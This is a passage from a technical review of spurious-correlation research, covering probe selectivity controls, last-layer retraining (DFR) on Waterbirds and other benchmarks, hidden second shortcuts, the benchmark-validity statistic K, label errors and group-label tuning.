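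Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could learn the arbitrary control task almost as well.

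Selectivity can also change which representation looks better. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). The first layer may just make individual words easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports the use of controls but criticises Hewitt and Liang's. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same tag everywhere, so a probe does best on the control by pure memorisation. The control may therefore be too unlike real language to be a fair baseline. Their method is still used as a reference point, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation.

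DFR is less exposed to this problem than probes with hidden layers, because its new layer is linear and has a strong l1 penalty. To adapt Hewitt and Liang's control to Waterbirds, researchers could divide the species into two random sets of the same sizes as the real classes and fit a new last layer to tell the sets apart. The Waterbirds label depends only on a bird's species, just as their control tag depends only on the word. Labelling each photograph at random would make a poor control, because the test photographs are new and memorised labels could not help. If the new layer separated the random sets almost as well as the real classes, decoded accuracy would mainly show that the network can identify species, and that the reweighting set taught the last layer which ones are waterbirds.

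Control tasks do not test whether the original network uses the property a probe finds. For example, a new layer can identify waterbirds from the frozen ImageNet network's representation, even though that network never had a waterbird output. Testing use requires changing the input and observing the original classifier, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with grey backgrounds. This concern applies to claims about the original classifier. The repaired classifier does use what the new layer extracts, although that may not be the property the researchers had in mind.

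### A second shortcut

The balanced reweighting set removes the correlation between the label and one known feature. Another feature that predicts the label can remain, and the new layer is likely to use it. This can raise the benchmark score while making the classifier worse, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a representation contains three yes-or-no signals. The core signal points to the correct label 85% of the time, the background 95% of the time, and a watermark 90% of the time. The three are independent given the label. With unlimited data and no regularization, logistic regression weights each signal by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the signal is right. The weights are 1.7 for the core signal, 2.9 for the background and 2.2 for the watermark.

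Balancing the groups by background reduces the background's weight to zero and leaves the watermark's at 2.2 and the core signal's at 1.7, so the watermark now always outweighs the core signal.

| Test examples | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background misleads (worst group on the benchmark) | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Watermark misleads, background correct 95% of the time | 80.8% | 0.0% |

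Before retraining, a correct background and a correct core signal could together outweigh a misleading watermark. After retraining, the classifier always predicts the class the watermark indicates. The benchmark score would improve by 13.5 points as long as the watermark remained 90% reliable in the test set. The decoded accuracy of 90% would also be higher than the core signal alone could give.

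Balancing the backgrounds does remove some other shortcuts. If boats appear in photographs only because the background is water, a boat gives no information about the bird beyond what the background gives, so balancing makes boats uninformative too. Only shortcuts that still predict the label within each background remain.

The watermark example is a case of the Whac-a-Mole effect, which Li and colleagues documented in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). *Peel, Don't Whack* states that the field still lacks a theory of when the effect occurs. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for handling several shortcuts at once, also leaves open how shortcuts interact. In some of its experiments, combining a strong shortcut with a weak one seemed to make the model rely less on the strong one, so adding a shortcut does not always make matters worse.

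*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that standard tests mainly confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, not that it uses features relevant to the task. Even concluding from decoded accuracy that the core feature is readable therefore requires assuming that no other property predicts the label in both the reweighting set and the test set.

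### Comparisons that would support a stronger claim

To claim that training taught a network the core feature, researchers need to compare how accurately the feature can be decoded before and after training, with a transfer control like the one for Dominoes. It is also useful to have a ceiling from a network trained without the spurious correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds without the correlation, and it scored 91.9% in its worst group, about the same as DFR's 92.9% on the standard version. The ERM representation therefore seems to have lost little on this task, although the two figures come from different versions of the dataset.

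To test whether the repaired classifier ignores the background, researchers need pairs of images showing the same bird on different backgrounds, so they can count how many predictions change. Group accuracies can hide these changes, because a new background may make some wrong predictions right and as many right ones wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet-9. The test would also suit the skin images, with the same kind of patch pasted onto both benign and malignant lesions.

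To claim robustness to more than one shortcut, researchers need a second labelled feature that they did not use to balance the reweighting set or choose the penalty. They can then check whether accuracy falls below the original classifier's on examples where that feature misleads. Average accuracy over all examples would not reveal such a drop if those examples were rare.

The strongest claim is that the representation does not encode the spurious feature. If that is true, a linear layer should predict the feature no better than chance among examples with the same label, making the limit 2A − 1 zero. Classifiers with hidden layers should also fail, and testing them matters because they may detect a feature that no linear layer can. Those tests would need a control like Hewitt and Liang's, since such classifiers can also learn arbitrary tasks.

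## How valid the benchmarks are

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that different benchmarks often give conflicting results about which training methods reduce reliance on spurious features. If the benchmarks all measured this reliance, their results should be roughly consistent.

Bell and colleagues compared scores from SubpopBench, for which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Change is Hard*, 2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. Methods that did well on Waterbirds did only slightly better than average on CelebA, and tended to do worse than average on NICO++, which has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts such as grass, water and dim light. DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and the second lowest on NICO++. Bell and colleagues rule out the explanation that one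 benchmark is too easy to separate the methods, because the standard deviations across methods were similar, at 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++, although the average scores were 78.4% and 37.8%.

### Different kinds of shift

Some disagreement is to be expected, because the datasets pose different problems. Yang and colleagues describe an input x as a core part c and an attribute a, such as the background, and write the probability of a label y as

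P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] · [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] · P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core feature, which is assumed to stay the same between training and test data. The second changes if an attribute accompanies one label unusually often (a spurious correlation), if some attributes are rare, or if test data contain attributes absent in training. The third changes if some classes are rare.

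By this classification, Waterbirds, CelebA and two of the other datasets contain a spurious correlation. NICO++, MultiNLI and CivilComments do not, although rare attributes affect all three. This conflicts with how most of the literature uses MultiNLI and CivilComments.

NICO++ is also a difficult dataset for DFR. It has 360 combinations of object and context, some with no training images, and its 8,726 validation images average 24 per combination. A last layer for 60 classes on a ResNet-50 has about 123,000 parameters. A network could therefore represent the objects well and still get a low decoded accuracy, because DFR has too few images to fit the last layer. Nobody has tested this explanation of DFR's low rank, but it is a reason not to judge frozen models by their scores on NICO++.

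### Three requirements and the statistic K

Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should meet three requirements:

- **ERM failure.** An ERM network should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
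- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should agree more with benchmarks that pose a similar problem than with those that pose a different one.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use K, which compares two networks with the same architecture. One is trained with ERM. The other is trained with each example's loss multiplied by N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n the size of the example's group. On Waterbirds, this weight is about 86 for a waterbird on land and 1.4 for a landbird on land. Then

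K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted network) / P(labels of the worst group | ERM network) ]

A high K means the reweighted network gives much more probability than the ERM network to the correct labels in the worst group. K is 1.32 on Waterbirds, 2.39 on CelebA and −0.01 on ImageNet-9. These values are presumably averages per example, because K would normally be much larger if it were calculated by multiplying the probabilities of hundreds of test examples. If the logarithm is natural, the reweighted network typically gives a correct label 3.7 times as much probability as the ERM network on Waterbirds, 11 times as much on CelebA and about the same on ImageNet-9.

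K is meant to reflect how strong the correlation is and how easily a network can learn each feature. Mutual information, a common alternative, reflects only how often labels and attributes occur together. Calculated from the training counts, it is 0.37 on Waterbirds and 0.06 on CelebA, whereas K ranks the two datasets in the opposite order. On altered versions of Waterbirds, K rose when the correlation was stronger or when noise covered the birds, and fell when noise covered the backgrounds.

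K may also partly measure class imbalance. Reweighting the groups on CelebA raises the share of blond people in the total loss from 15% to 50%, which makes a network more likely to predict "blond" for everyone. In experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, class balancing alone greatly improved last-layer retraining on CelebA. Some of CelebA's high K could therefore have little to do with gender. Bell and colleagues did not separate the effect of class imbalance from that of gender.

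The value for ImageNet-9 is weak evidence about how much a network relies on backgrounds. The SubpopBench version has no background labels, so the methods use the class labels as groups. Weights based on class can't reduce a network's reliance on the background, so K would be near zero even if that reliance were heavy. The tests with swapped backgrounds are much better evidence.

### Which benchmarks pass

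To measure convergent validity, Bell and colleagues correlated each benchmark's method scores with those of every other benchmark and calculated how fast the correlation fell as the difference in K grew. A value of 0.41 means the correlation fell by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
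| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

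(CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and MetaShift contains cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors.)

ImageNet-9 fails all three requirements. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity, and Bell and colleagues treat the rest, including NICO++, as valid. They built Animals vs. Plants as a check, with a geographical correlation that networks can hardly use, so it should fail. It still passes the first two requirements, which shows why the third is needed. However, the requirements have no fixed thresholds, and MetaShift passes with almost the same discriminative power as Animals vs. Plants.

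The evidence for two of these verdicts is weaker than the table suggests. Bell and colleagues also made Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. The two benchmarks have the same K and should agree closely, which raises the convergent validity of both. MultiNLI's result must depend mostly on comparisons with image benchmarks, because CivilComments is the only other text benchmark. But Bell and colleagues warn that K values from BERT and ResNet-50 are not comparable.

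They also tested whether K helps to choose a method for a new dataset, by taking the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. This did at least as well as choosing by average score on five of eight datasets, but the gains were small and there was one large loss, on MetaShift. The methods chosen using K averaged 71.8% over the eight datasets, compared with 72.3% for ReSample, which draws examples from each group equally often and had the best average on valid benchmarks.

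Bell and colleagues recommend against using CelebA at all because its labels record each person's gender as one of two values assigned by an outside annotator.

None of these results directly validates the benchmarks for ranking frozen models. The methods all started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 or BERT, so discriminative power here reflects differences between training methods rather than between representations. ERM failure also matters less when every network gets a new last layer. A version of K for frozen models could compare two last layers on the same representation, one fitted with group weights and one without, but this remains untested.

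### Two different winners on Waterbirds

DFR ranks first on Waterbirds in the comparison that shows the benchmarks disagreeing, but LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, ranks first in the table of results by Bell and colleagues. The winners probably differ because the scores come from different experiments. The comparison uses scores published by Yang and colleagues, while the table uses new runs by Bell and colleagues, who tried 16 random settings for each method and trained the best one with three random seeds. They don't comment on the change of winner.

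In the new runs, LISA scored 87.0% and simple reweighting 86.7%. With 642 test images in the smallest groups, each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so the order of the two methods could easily change. DFR must have scored 87.0% or less, at least 5.9 points below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for it on the same dataset. Decoded accuracies from different papers may differ by as much even if the frozen networks are the same.

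### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

*MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds in Waterbirds are mislabeled as waterbirds because their species names are similar to those of waterbirds, and it provides a corrected version of the dataset. Most papers, including the one by Hill and colleagues, still use the original labels.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) labels the Eastern Towhee, a songbird, as "water" in a list of bird species. A likely cause is a text search for waterbird names. The list of waterbirds in *Just Train Twice* includes "tern", which also appears in "Eastern". The same search would match the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee, two other landbirds in CUB.

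CUB has about 59 images per species, and Waterbirds has 2,663 images labelled as waterbirds. If all three species have the wrong label, they make up nearly 7% of those images. A classifier that sorted every bird by its real type would then score only about 93% on waterbirds, close to the best ResNet-50 results. A ConvNeXt network reached 97.2%, so its last layer would have had to learn some of the wrong labels.

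Labeling errors could distort a ranking of frozen models. If a network represents individual species in detail, the new layer can learn that towhees count as waterbirds, but it can't learn this from a network with a good general feature for waterbirds. Comparing decoded accuracy on the original and corrected labels would test this.

About 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong, according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020). Most of these errors probably matter less for Waterbirds, because confusing two species of gull still leaves the bird in the waterbird class.

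### Several versions of CivilComments

Some papers merge all identities in CivilComments into one feature, giving four groups, while others score 16 overlapping groups. The training set also differs in size, with 148,304 comments in SubpopBench and 269,038 in the version Hill and colleagues used.

Even specialists mix up the versions. The DFR paper by Kirichenko and colleagues follows the 16-group protocol, but Hill and colleagues list it among those that merge the identities. The paper's DFR score of 70.1% also looks like a 16-group result, since Izmailov and colleagues got 78.8% with four groups.

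The four-group version averages over all comments that mention any identity, which can hide a failure on one identity. It could therefore favour a frozen model that handles common identities well and a rare one badly. No study has compared how frozen models rank under the two versions.

### A validation set easier than the training set

Waterbirds is the only one of the four standard datasets whose training and held-out data have different distributions, because its birds correlate with their backgrounds only in the training set. DFR therefore gets 133 waterbirds on land from the validation set, more than twice as many as the training set contains.

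In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept a representation fixed and fitted group-balanced last layers to either training or validation data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. The gap was smaller on CelebA, with scores of 87.6% and 89.4%. CelebA's smallest training group has 1,387 examples, compared with 56 on Waterbirds.

The validation data are also new to the extractor, so the number of minority images does not explain all of the 19-point gap on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues found a gap of less than 3 points with an l1 penalty and averaged fits, which suggests the fitting procedure matters too.

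Researchers comparing frozen models give every network the same validation set, so this advantage need not change the ranking. But it makes the scores a poor guide to how well the same networks could be repaired when balanced data are scarce. The ranking could also change then, because a network whose bird features are spread over many entries would probably need more examples.

### Tuning on group labels

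Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) point out in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* that many methods presented as needing no group labels use them to choose their settings. Someone without those labels could not choose settings this way and might get a much lower score.

Yang and colleagues found a partial solution, which is to choose the model with the best accuracy on its worst class. This needs only ordinary labels and worked surprisingly well. They also found that worst-group accuracy can conflict with other goals, such as precision (the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct). For example, suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of the blond people in the CelebA test set and 90% of the others, and does equally well for men and women. Its worst-group accuracy is 90%, but only 58% of its "blond" answers are correct because people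 without blond hair are far more numerous.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender examined tuning under harder conditions, with few minority examples even in the validation data. Besides DFR and group DRO, they tried three methods based on explanations of a network's decisions:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in a representation that corresponds to the spurious feature. It then replaces each example's position along that direction with the average for examples without the feature.
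- RR-ClArC continues training with a penalty on sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds edited images to the training data, and gave the most consistent improvements.

All the methods started from a network that already relied on the spurious feature. Each method that needs group labels was run once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy makes a heatmap of what influenced each prediction, then clusters similar heatmaps. It had trouble with complex features and severe imbalance.

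Delzer and Bender conclude that tuning is unreliable when the validation set has too few minority examples. Sampling error explains why. With 13 waterbirds on land, as in the version of Waterbirds used by Holstege and colleagues, the measured accuracy of a classifier whose true accuracy on that group is 80% has a standard error of 11 points. With the usual 133 images, the standard error is 3.5 points. Choosing among a dozen settings using 13 images therefore depends largely on luck.

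Decoded accuracy also depends on tuning, because DFR chooses its penalty by worst-group accuracy on half of the validation set. A network whose best penalty is unusual could rank too low if the search misses that penalty. Reporting decoded accuracy at every penalty strength would reveal this problem, but the 2022 backbone comparisons reported only one score per network.

### The latest scores

The most recent comparison found for this report, by Wang and colleagues (August 2026), covers three of the standard benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracies for selected methods.

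| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | none | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| XRM with group DRO | none | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| AFR | validation, for tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% |
| Group DRO | training; validation for tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | validation, for fitting and tuning | 89.0% | 89.8% | 69.9% |
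| DFR | validation, for fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| GSR | validation, for fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 87.0% | 71.7% |
| ProME | validation, for fitting and tuning | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |

XRM infers groups without any group labels, and GSR retrains the last layer on examples weighted by their estimated influence. ProME, the new method, splits the training data in half according to how well each example matches the average representation of its class. It trains the network to behave similarly on both halves, saves several versions during training, fits a DFR layer to each, and keeps the one that does best on the validation set. Wang and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers with different protocols, so small differences between scores mean little.

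With ResNet-50, Waterbirds and CelebA can hardly separate the best methods any more. On Waterbirds, ProME leads a method from 2022 by 0.2 points. Over ten random seeds, ProME averaged 92.5%, slightly below DFR. On CelebA, the best method and DFR differ by 1.5 points, or about three photographs of blond men.

CivilComments still appears to have room for improvement, with ProME scoring 8.6 points above DFR. But four variants of ProME's first training stage that spanned 10 points on the dataset before last-layer retraining ended within 0.34 points of each other after it. That experiment used a shortened training schedule, but it suggests that much of the lead over DFR does not come from the new way of training the extractor. Applying the same last-layer procedure to an ordinary ERM network would show how much.

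The Waterbirds experiments support the same conclusion. Worst-group accuracy varied by 12.2 points across four variants before retraining and by 1.3 points after. Before retraining, ProME's penalty for behaving differently on the two halves raised the score from 73.0% to 78.9%. After retraining, the network trained with the penalty scored 90.3% and the one trained without it scored 90.7%. These results agree with the 2022 comparisons of training methods by Izmailov and colleagues.

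Frozen models that differ in their pretraining can differ in score by far more than the sampling error. On CelebA, for example, the gap between the frozen ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt XLarge is 15 points. Bell and colleagues did not study whether such differences are consistent across benchmarks, which is a question of convergent validity. Testing this would require fitting the last layer of many frozen networks with one fixed procedure and comparing the networks' rankings on every dataset.
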